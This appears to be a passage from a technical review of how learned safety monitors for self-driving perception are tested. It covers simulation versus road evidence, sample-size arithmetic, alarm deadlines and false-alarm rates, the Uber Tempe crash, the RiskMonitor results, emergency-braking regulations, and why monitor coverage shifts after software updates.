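The boundary is blurred, partly because CARLA's pedestrians move at random and the same case can end differently. In the experiments, the boundary is where 10% of similar cases are unsafe. Each case gets a closeness score based on how far the share of unsafe cases around it could be from 10%, allowing for uncertainty. A score of 0 would mean the case is exactly on the boundary. The table gives the average number of distinct cases found per run of about 1,300 simulations.

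| Closeness score below | MLCSHE | Standard genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

Random search found almost nothing near the boundary, which suggests that testers would get few useful cases by choosing settings at random. MLCSHE found the most cases overall, but the standard algorithm got closer to the boundary. Many of MLCSHE's cases were fairly similar to each other. Its count fell from 166.8 to 17.9 under a stricter definition of "distinct", compared with 8.0 for the standard algorithm. MLCSHE was still finding distinct cases when the simulations ran out, so it had not mapped the whole boundary.

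Cases near the boundary would be a demanding test for a monitor, because it would have to raise an alarm on one side but not the other. Sharifi and colleagues leave using the cases this way to future work. Testers would first have to repeat the search with a requirement about pedestrians. They would also need to measure how often a real detector produces outputs like the invented ones, since the search covers anything a detector could output.

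### Whether dataset results predict simulated ones

Running 1,300 simulations at about five minutes each takes more than four days on one computer, while testing on a dataset can take minutes. Researchers have studied whether dataset testing is a good substitute for simulation, but mainly with driving software rather than monitors.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path against recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, in which the software's decisions change what happens next, on 220 short routes in CARLA. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, a common dataset measure, did not reliably predict the Bench2Drive score for seven systems. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be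 perfect agreement because smaller distances are better. NAVSIM's combined score, which covers collisions, road edges and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score for eight systems.

The collision part of that score reached only 0.45, however, while the progress part reached 0.83. The 0.45 doesn't show how well collisions on a dataset predict collisions in simulation, because all eight systems had similar scores for avoiding collisions (97.8% to 99.5%) and Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in simulation because it drove too cautiously, so a system can score well on safety with recorded data and still get a mediocre result when it has to complete a route.

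Other comparisons are less favourable to testing on recorded data. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a path planner and found that those with better collision and time-to-collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in simulation. The paper suggests this may be because the recorded traffic did not react to the planner. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of one driving model. Two older error measures had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the simulated driving score. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, which still accounts for only about half of the variation in that score between variants.

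*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives a reason for the disagreement. Recorded data tests the software in situations that a human driver got into, whereas a car that drives itself also has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions. The survey therefore treats dataset scores as "proxy evidence". Recordings have the same limitation for testing a monitor, because a recording from a well-driven car contains few of the moments that follow a detector's mistake.

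*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that steer a car. It found that large errors on datasets of recorded driving always led to severe safety violations in simulation, but that tests on the datasets missed many other violations. If monitors behave similarly, a developer can reject a monitor that does badly on recorded data, but cannot approve one just because it does well.

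### Whether simulated results predict the road

Software can pass in a simulator that is easier than reality and then fail on the road, while a simulator that is harder than reality can make engineers spend time on failures that would never happen there. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in tests of two driving systems on indoor tracks with a small model car. One system located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them, and the other used a neural network to steer directly from camera images. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

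| System and course | Real car and sensors | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, every run succeeded in every kind of test. The disagreements appeared only in hard driving, where a monitor would matter.

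When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the difficult course, both on the real track and in simulation. Its earlier failures on the real track had therefore come from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. A monitor for perception errors would have had no errors to detect in that simulator. The last column is more encouraging, since mixing virtual obstacles into real sensor data produced the same number of failures as the real track. But the tests covered only a few runs with one model car at low speed.

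*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared more conditions on a similar model car, in 285 tests with blur, fog, noise or another fault in the camera images. The outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the real track in 58% of the tests, worse on the track in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. On the track, the car failed 25 (29%) of 86 tests that it had passed in simulation. Repeating only the 42 tests in which the driving network had been most uncertain in simulation would have found 21 of those 25 failures.

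By contrast, none of the 36 deliberate attacks on the images did more harm on the track than in simulation, and 16 did less. Whether a simulator understates or overstates the harm can therefore depend on the kind of fault, so a developer can't correct for the error with a single safety margin.

Researchers rarely trace differences between simulation and reality from the sensors to the final verdict. In a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only three that reported measurements of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, and even those did not necessarily show that one difference caused another. They call for public sets of paired tests that report how often simulation and reality disagree in each direction. They also point out that a virtual test procedure from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, allows idealised perception.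 A test with idealised perception can check braking and steering, but it can't show how well a monitor catches a detector's errors.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses at most 1% of the detector failures it should catch. If it missed exactly 1%, the chance of catching all of n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. A perfect result is convincing once that chance is no more than 5%:

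0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The monitor therefore has to catch all 299 cases. If the developer decides in advance to allow one miss, the test needs 473 cases, and if two are allowed, it needs 628. Demonstrating the 99.7% recall in view four's risk budget would take 998 cases without a miss.

These are minimum numbers, and a monitor that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. A monitor that misses 0.5% of failures, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 failures. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs either a much better monitor than required or a larger test that allows some misses.

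The requirement may also apply to each condition separately, to catch cases like SMIRK's construction worker. With 100 cases in heavy rain and no misses, the developer can claim only that the monitor misses at most 3% of failures in those conditions. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% for day, night and rain separately takes 299 cases with no misses in each, or 897 in total.

Wrong labels further increase the amount of testing needed. In the stop-sign example, a test with 100,000 images supports the 0.2% limit if the component overlooks fewer than 149 signs. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, and each wrong label might hide a failure, Kläs and colleagues lower the threshold from 149 to 64.

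Collecting the cases from ordinary driving would take a great deal of driving time. If the detector fails at one hazardous crossing in 1,000, the developer needs about 299,000 such crossings to see 299 failures. At one hazardous crossing per 100 hours, that is 29.9 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years.

### What simulation can supply

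A simulator can produce the same 299 failures in about a day if testers inject them and each run takes five minutes. If testers instead wait for the simulated detector to fail on its own, and it does so once in 1,000 crossings, 100 computers would need about ten days. In both cases, the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent and resemble those on the road.

Successive images of one pedestrian are not independent. If each encounter supplies 20 images, 299 images come from about 15 encounters. If images from the same encounter always give the same result, 15 encounters without a miss show only that the monitor misses the pedestrian in at most 18% of encounters. Encounters can also be related, for instance when they all use the same few human figures or the same street.

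Simulated runs also share the simulator's mistakes. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the simulator makes pedestrians so easy to see that even a poor monitor would pass. A million passes would not reduce that chance, because a poor monitor would also have passed every run. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that repetition reduces random variation but not errors in the model. The formula also fails for cases from a guided search, which are not a random sample, and for cases that developers have already used to adjust the monitor.

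Pairing simulated runs with real ones can reduce the number of real tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run n scenes both in reality and in simulation, and another k in simulation only. They use the paired runs to correct the simulated average. If ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(V / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (n + k))

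where V is the variance of the real results. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, ρ was 0.995. With 138 paired runs and 781 extra simulations, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real runs. For a walking robot whose real and simulated results had a correlation of only 0.07, the simulations saved no real tests.

Even with perfect correlation, the formula gives V / (n + k), so a simulated scene never counts for more than a real one. Luo and colleagues also assume that all the scenes are a random sample of the intended driving, and their method estimates averages rather than rare failures. Every run provides a distance to average, but a sample of 138 ordinary drives would probably contain no crashes, so nobody could calculate how well simulated crashes predict real ones.

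To check whether the simulator reproduces the monitor's misses, the developer would have to stage the hazards on a track and repeat each one in the simulator. If the monitor gives the same result in all of 60 independent pairs, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that track and simulator disagree in at most 4.9% of such cases. That bound is too high to support a 1% limit on misses, because the simulator could still fail to reproduce several misses in every 100 failures. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 track runs without a mismatch, which is as many as testing the monitor directly on the track would take. The simulator is still useful for choosing which runs to stage and for covering weather that the track does not have.

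## How early an alarm must come and how many false alarms are tolerable

A test's result depends on which alarms the tester counts as correct. Under some scoring rules, an alarm half a second before impact is correct, though the car can hardly slow down in that time. An alarm must come early enough for the car to brake. Engineers can make a monitor warn earlier by lowering its threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare real hazards are and how much harm a needless stop does.

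### The latest useful alarm

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a fixed obstacle. After an alarm, it keeps its speed for a delay τ while the software and brakes respond, and then brakes at a constant rate a. Before it stops, it covers the distance

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in d/v seconds. To prevent the crash, the alarm must therefore come at least

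t = τ + v / (2a)

before the moment of impact. The table uses a delay of 0.3 seconds, with braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a slippery one.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Latest useful alarm, dry | Latest useful alarm, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 0.8 s | 1.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 1.2 s | 2.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 57 m | 2.0 s | 3.8 s |

A test with a fixed window doesn't account for these differences. If it counts every alarm in the last 3 seconds before a crash as correct, as EvoEye's frame labels do, then at 100 km/h on a dry road, alarms in about the last two thirds of the window come too late to prevent the crash. On the slippery road, every alarm in the window comes too late. Only alarms more than 3.8 seconds before the crash could prevent it, and the test counts those as false. A monitor tuned to score well on such a test could therefore warn too late.

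A tester can correct this by calculating the deadline for each crash from the car's speed, its brakes and the road surface, and counting an alarm as timely only if it comes before that deadline. The tester also needs to set an earliest time, or an alarm a minute before the crash would count. If alarms count from 2 seconds before the deadline, the window for a timely alarm at 100 km/h on a dry road runs from 4.0 to 2.0 seconds before impact, and at 30 km/h from 2.8 to 0.8 seconds.

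Late alarms deserve a separate score, because braking still makes the collision less severe. If the alarm comes t seconds before impact, too late to stop but with some time left to brake, the car hits the obstacle at

√(v² − 2av(t − τ))

For a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, an alarm 1.0 second before a collision lowers the impact speed to 22 km/h, while an alarm 0.5 seconds before lowers it only to 44 km/h.

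The delay τ must include any time the system takes to confirm an alarm. If the monitor makes ten judgements a second and the car brakes only after ten alarms in a row, the tenth alarm comes 0.9 seconds after the first. At 50 km/h, the first alarm would then have to come 2.1 seconds before impact instead of 1.2.

The formula needs changes for moving objects. When the car is catching up with a vehicle that keeps a steady speed, v is the difference between their speeds. A later alarm can be enough for a pedestrian crossing the road, because she may walk clear of a car that has slowed but not stopped. But if she steps out after the deadline has passed, as the child in Santa Monica apparently did, an alarm that relies on seeing her comes too late for the car to stop before reaching her.

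### From a false positive rate to false alarms per hour

If a monitor judges ten frames a second and nearly all of them are harmless, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 1,800 false positives an hour. A rate of 0.1% still produces about 36, and a rate of 0.001%, which would look perfect in most papers, produces one about every three hours.

How much those frames disturb the drive depends on how they are spread. The 1,800 frames make up 18 false alarms if each alarm lasts 10 seconds, but 1,800 if each lasts a single frame. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so alarms usually span several consecutive frames, and a tester has to group these into events before counting.

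The number of false alarms depends on how the tester groups alarm frames into events. Suppose an alarm flickers on and off with every frame for 10 seconds, at 10 frames per second. If each unbroken run counts as an event, there are 50 false alarms. If the tester joins runs less than a second apart, there is one. The better rule matches the car's reaction. A car that brakes for at least two seconds after any alarm would brake once during the flicker, which agrees with the count of one.

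Dangerous frames also need to be grouped by hazard, because a monitor that flags half of them might warn of every crash halfway through the dangerous period, or warn of half the crashes from the start and miss the rest.

Once both are counted as events, the tester can compare their numbers. In the town example from view four, the car needs its monitor once in 100,000 hours, so a monitor that raises one false alarm every 2.8 hours would raise about 36,000 false alarms for each needed one.

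Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one needless emergency stop in 1,000 ends with another vehicle hitting the car from behind. In the town example, the monitor and brakes prevent 99% of the 10⁻⁵ crashes that would otherwise happen per hour. If both kinds of crash are equally bad, the monitor does more harm than good once it raises more than about one false alarm per 100 hours. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as being hit from behind, the break-even rate is about one false alarm per hour. Passengers would probably stop using the car at a much lower rate than that, so comfort may set a stricter limit than safety.

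Testers can measure false alarms without waiting for a hazard. They need about 300 hours of representative driving with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours, assuming that false alarms occur independently. A test fleet can manage that, and it is far less than the 29.9 million hours it would take to observe 299 detector failures in the same town.

### A pause to rule out false alarms

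The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, had a function that delayed its reaction to limit false alarms. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the function worked on the night of the crash.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back from braking for one second, the "action suppression" mentioned in the first section. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over, though the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the hazard remained after the pause, and braking up to the software's limits would avoid the collision completely, it braked up to those limits. If such braking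 would not avoid the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

This design could hardly ever work for an obstacle that stayed in the car's path. It defined an emergency as a situation in which the permitted braking was already insufficient, and after another second at nearly the same speed, the car would need to brake even harder. The software's braking could avoid the collision only if something changed during the pause, such as the pedestrian moving away or the alarm turning out to be false. The design therefore depended on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

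The car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) when it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. For a fixed obstacle at that speed, with braking at 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a deadline of 1.7 seconds. The pause increases this to 2.7 seconds, and the limit on how fast braking could build up adds roughly another 0.7. The software therefore had to recognise a danger more than 3 seconds ahead to stop the car.

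The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, it was too late to stop within the car's braking limit. The car hit her at 39 mph, but if it had braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have slowed to about 25 mph by impact. At the 0.92 g that police calculated it could reach on that road, it would have slowed to about 17 mph.

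Uber had also switched off the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its brake would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

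Uber's concern about needless braking had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB does not report how many followed a needless stop. Uber dealt with the risk by delaying the reaction to every emergency, real or false, even though its system often recognised real ones late. After the crash, it changed the software to brake up to the limit even when braking could only reduce the impact, and to keep an object's movement history when the software reclassified the object. It also left Volvo's emergency brake available during automated driving.

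### RiskMonitor on recorded drives

RiskMonitor is a learned monitor whose results look excellent in one test and discouraging in another. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025, revised 2026) presents two versions of it for end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that turn camera images into a planned path.

Developers train such planners partly with a collision loss, a penalty that rises above zero when the planned path comes too close to another road user. RiskMonitor is a small separate network that predicts, without changing the planner, whether this penalty would be above zero for the 3-second path the planner has just produced. It predicts only yes or no because the size of the penalty depends on how much the vehicles' outlines overlap and does not depend on speed.

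The first version, RiskMonitor-T, takes as input the planner's tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent the car's own plan and each nearby road user just before the planner converts them into paths. It learns which road users matter most for the current plan. The second version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the distance between the planned path and each road user's predicted path at half-second intervals. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to its overall estimate, because one dangerous road user is enough to cause a collision.

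Harmless plans far outnumber dangerous ones in the training data, so the developers trained four copies of each monitor and averaged their predictions. Each copy's training set contained all the dangerous plans and a different quarter of the harmless ones.

They tested both versions with four planners on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. A plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within 1 m of where another road user actually went. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans did, depending on the planner. This definition is broad, and many of the "collisions" were probably near misses. UniAD's official evaluation, which counts overlapping outlines, finds collisions in only 0.61% of its plans at the 3-second mark. The gap is partly because UniAD makes a final correction to avoid collisions, and the monitor's test uses the plan from before that correction.

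The table compares the two monitors with a hand-written rule that applies the same 1 m test to the planner's predictions of where other road users will go.

| Planner | AUROC: rule | AUROC: T | AUROC: G | Precision at 70% recall: rule | Precision at 70% recall: T | Precision at 70% recall: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 19% | 24% | 37% |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 11% | 23% | 37% |
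| GenAD | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 15% | 31% | 43% |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 15% | 28% | 37% |

RiskMonitor-G had the best score on both measures for every planner. The rule was often right when it predicted a collision, but it gave roughly half of the real collisions a score of zero, so it could not rank them above harmless plans. With UniAD and VAD, the developers also tested a set of five separately trained planners that voted on the danger, and RiskMonitor-G outperformed it.

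An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many false alarms. RiskMonitor-G had to flag about a tenth of UniAD's harmless plans to catch 70% of the dangerous ones. The recordings contain two labelled moments a second, so this rate amounts to nearly 700 false flags in an hour of driving.

Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected, which is the failure that matters most for pedestrian braking. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 75% of these collisions for VAD but only 17.5% for UniAD. UniAD passes only the objects it is tracking to its later stages, so the monitor gets little information about the others. The monitor caught 79% of the collisions with objects that UniAD had detected. Its AUROC is equally good for both planners, so that measure alone does not show how many more of the undetected-object collisions it misses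 for UniAD.

### One false alarm every two minutes

RiskMonitor's developers also grouped their results into events. They counted a run of consecutive flagged moments as one false alarm if there was no dangerous plan during the run or in the 3 seconds after it, and a run of consecutive dangerous plans as one collision episode. They then set each monitor's threshold to produce a fixed number of false alarms per minute and counted the collision episodes it detected. The table shows the results for RiskMonitor-G.

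| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| VAD | 34% | 46% | 71% |
| GenAD | 48% | 69% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | 54% | 58% | 73% |

Even with one false alarm every 2 minutes, the monitor missed about half or more of the episodes. The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence interval around UniAD's 53% runs from 41% to 65%. For SparseDrive, the hand-written rule did slightly better than RiskMonitor-G at one false alarm a minute, though the difference was within the margin of error.

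The alarm may have come too late in some of the detected episodes. An episode counts as detected if the alarm comes at any time from 3 seconds before its start until its end, and nobody checked whether the car could still have stopped. Applying the deadline formula to each episode could only lower the percentages.

The test cannot measure lower false-alarm rates because the validation recordings total only 50 minutes. If a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, a tester could claim with 95% confidence only that it raises fewer than about 3.6 an hour. The paper makes the same point about a target of one false alarm an hour, and says its results on recorded data do not show that the monitor is ready for use. The recordings are also cut into 20-second scenes, so an alarm that would have continued past the end of a scene stops there.

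### Why the same monitor did so well in simulation

The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates new camera images from recorded scenes as the car moves, and adds a road user on a collision course. The developers connected each monitor to UniAD. When the estimated risk first reached the threshold, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and kept braking until the run ended. The developers ran 20 combinations of scene and scenario 50 times each, and tested no monitor on scenes it had trained on.

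| Scenario | Collision rate: UniAD alone | With rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The hand-written rule alone achieved about three quarters of the fall from 63.9% to 23.7%. The learned monitors helped most with oncoming vehicles, which approach fast and leave little time to react. Braking also helps less there, because an oncoming vehicle can still hit a stopped car.

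These results are consistent with the ones from recorded drives. RiskMonitor-G was about equally good at telling dangerous moments from harmless ones in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.87 on simulated UniAD data and 0.90 on nuScenes. But dangerous moments made up 50.4% of the simulated data and 8.1% of the recordings. The developers had chosen the number of simulated runs to get a roughly even split.

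A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on how common dangerous moments are. If a monitor catches 80% of dangerous moments and flags 10% of harmless ones, about 89% of its alarms are right when half of all moments are dangerous, and 41% when 8.1% are. When one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 12,500 is right. RiskMonitor-G's results follow the same pattern. When its threshold was set to catch half of the dangerous moments, its precision was 95% in the simulated data and 63% in the recordings.

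The braking test also did not penalize false alarms, because every scenario in it was dangerous, and the thresholds reflected this. At those thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6% and 20% of harmless moments in the scenes used to set them. If those rates held in ordinary driving at two judgements a second, the monitor would flag between about 430 and 1,400 harmless moments an hour, and the first false alarm would stop the car.

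The tests show that RiskMonitor-G can recognise many dangerous plans early enough for braking to help, at least in these simulated scenes, but that it raises far too many false alarms to control the brakes of an ordinary car. The developers describe the braking as a proof of concept and do not claim that it is ready for real roads.

### What emergency-braking rules require

Regulators have already had to balance late braking against needless braking for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. These systems support a human driver, while a learned safety monitor supports an automated one, but both are used to determine when to stop the car.

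The US regulator, NHTSA, adopted its standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended it that November. The system must brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h and for a pedestrian at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests at speeds up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the test vehicle or dummy. Carmakers asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and it refused.

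The standard does not specify when the brake must come on. NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the test for vehicles ahead to make clear that timing is not part of the test. A no-contact rule still implies a deadline, since a car that brakes too late will hit the target. At 73 km/h, with the delay and dry-road braking used above, that deadline is 1.6 seconds before impact for a fixed obstacle. Carmakers pointed to government tests in which the time-to-collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers 1.7 m in that time, so the manufacturer must set the brake to come on early enough to allow for the variation.

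They also asked for several attempts at each test, such as five successes out of seven, and the regulator refused that too. A system that avoids contact 90% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 97% chance of passing five out of seven. Its chance of passing all of ten different tests is 35% with single runs and 77% with the five-out-of-seven rule.

FMVSS 127 also has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. These tests can catch a system that reliably mistakes metal in the road for an obstacle, but they show little about how often a system brakes for no reason. If each test run lasts 10 seconds, a system that brakes at random once every three hours on average would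 have about a 0.2% chance of doing so during the two runs.

UN Regulation 152 applies to cars and vans in many other countries, including those of the EU. It requires emergency braking for vehicles ahead at speeds between 10 and 60 km/h and for pedestrians between 20 and 60 km/h. Unlike the US standard, it allows a collision at reduced speed in the upper part of these speed ranges. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) similarly aims to avoid collisions with cars, pedestrians and bicycles or make them less severe.

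Regulation 152 deals with needless braking mainly by having the manufacturer demonstrate how the system avoids it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a supplement, in force since September 2021, that revised how authorities assess "robustness against false reaction". A supplement from January 2021 covers the number of test runs and the analysis of failures.

The UN rules are still changing. France submitted a paper on false activation in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed to set up a new group on emergency braking, and a representative of the carmakers' association OICA warned that wider tests could lead to more false positives, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record. At the group's June meeting, Australia proposed that the road grip specified for tests be treated as a minimum, and industry objected,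 according to GlobalAutoRegs. Grip limits the braking rate *a* in the deadline formula, so it affects how late a system can brake and still pass. The group scheduled further meetings for September and November 2026.

NHTSA, the US regulator, has proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 24 November 2026). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

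The proposal is not yet final, and NHTSA is asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Neither FMVSS 127 nor Regulation 152 currently limits the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

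## Whether a test result still holds after the driving software changes

Every result so far comes from testing one version of a driving system. Carmakers keep retraining the driving software on new data from their vehicles, so the tested version is soon replaced. A developer who has measured a monitor's coverage (the share of the driving system's crashes that the monitor and brakes prevent) would like to reuse that figure after each update.

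### The case for testing the two parts separately

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, reject the argument for reusing a monitor's measured coverage after the driving software changes. That argument calculates the crash rate by multiplying the rate of hazardous situations by the share in which the monitor fails to prevent a crash. In the town example from view four, detector failures would cause 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour without the monitor, and a monitor that prevents 99% of them would reduce the rate to 10⁻⁷.

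The developer can measure the detector's failure rate on the road and the monitor's coverage in simulation. This takes much less testing than measuring the crash rate itself. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours without a crash, a hundred times as many hours as showing that a rate is below 10⁻⁵. If coverage were a fixed property of the monitor, an update to the detector would change only the failure rate, and a detector that failed half as often would halve the crash rate.

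Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory" because coverage depends on the driving software. Suppose the old detector has 1,000 failures in 100 million hours that would each cause a crash, and the monitor and brakes prevent 990 of those crashes. An update removes 500 failures, all of kinds that the monitor caught, and introduces 5 new ones that it cannot catch. The detector now fails about half as often, but 15 crashes happen in 100 million hours instead of 10, because coverage has fallen from 99% to 97%. A developer using the old coverage would have predicted about 5 crashes.

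### Why coverage depends on the driving software

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse systems in which a main component does the work and a checker looks for its errors. The checker checks the main component's output, so replacing the main component changes the cases to be checked, even if the roads stay the same.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that the main component fails and C(x) the probability that the checker catches such a failure. The overall probability of an uncaught failure is

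P × (1 − C̄) − cov(θ, C)

where P and C̄ are the averages of θ and C, weighted by how often each input occurs. The covariance is negative if the checker is weakest where the main component fails most often. Uncaught failures are then more common than the simple product suggests.

For monitor B in the earlier three-condition example, the simple product predicts 75 failures without an alarm per million hazardous crossings. The true figure is more than 120, because the detector fails most often in heavy rain, where the monitor is worst.

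Weighting the monitor's results by the detector's failures avoids this error, but the weights fit only one version of the detector. If an update removed three quarters of the daytime failures and changed nothing else, the detector would fail 45% less often. Failures without an alarm would fall by only 18%, because a larger share of the remaining failures would happen at night and in rain.

Popov and Strigini note that a new main component can, in principle, move the checker's coverage to any value between 0 and 100%. A change to a component is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without causing any on inputs that the component used to handle. Fixing a bug that the checker always caught can make the whole system worse if the fix introduces a bug that the checker misses.

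Retraining a driving model can easily break that condition. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated path planners on one group of driving situations at a time and measured their errors on the others. Training a planner called PlanTF on the "stationary" group lowered its average error on the other six groups in only 2 of 12 runs, and the median change was an increase of 0.49 m. These are errors in the planned path, not crashes, but any of them could expose a monitor to a situation that the old planner never produced.

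Popov and Strigini also doubt that injected faults can substitute for real ones, since a checker may catch most of the injected faults but few of the real ones. They accept such tests where there is a specific reason to expect the same mix of faults. For example, exposing a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service produces the same kinds of fault more often. Nobody has a comparable argument for expecting the same mix of faults from one version of a neural network to the next.

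Very simple monitors may be an exception. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) considers a second channel so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly call it perfect. If a monitor and its brakes prevented every crash, no update to the driving software could lower their coverage. A learned monitor has no readable rule to analyse in this way. Even a hand-written monitor may have gaps by design, for example if its rule considers only objects straight ahead.

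### One controller at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether better driving software can reduce coverage. In the CARLA simulator, they trained a single neural network to do everything from perception to steering and braking, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was the same for all five versions and used no machine learning. It tracked objects ahead by comparing two consecutive laser scans, and braked when the car was going too fast for its distance from one of them.

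The researchers combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds to make 2,400 scenarios, and ran all five controllers on each. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same driving with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last 2 seconds before the recorded crash. Without that restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough to avoid the hazard by accident, and the monitor would have received credit for it.

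The second and fifth controllers were the two safest without a monitor. The table shows how the results changed from the second to the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 to 0.29 | 76% to 57% | 0.120 to 0.125 |
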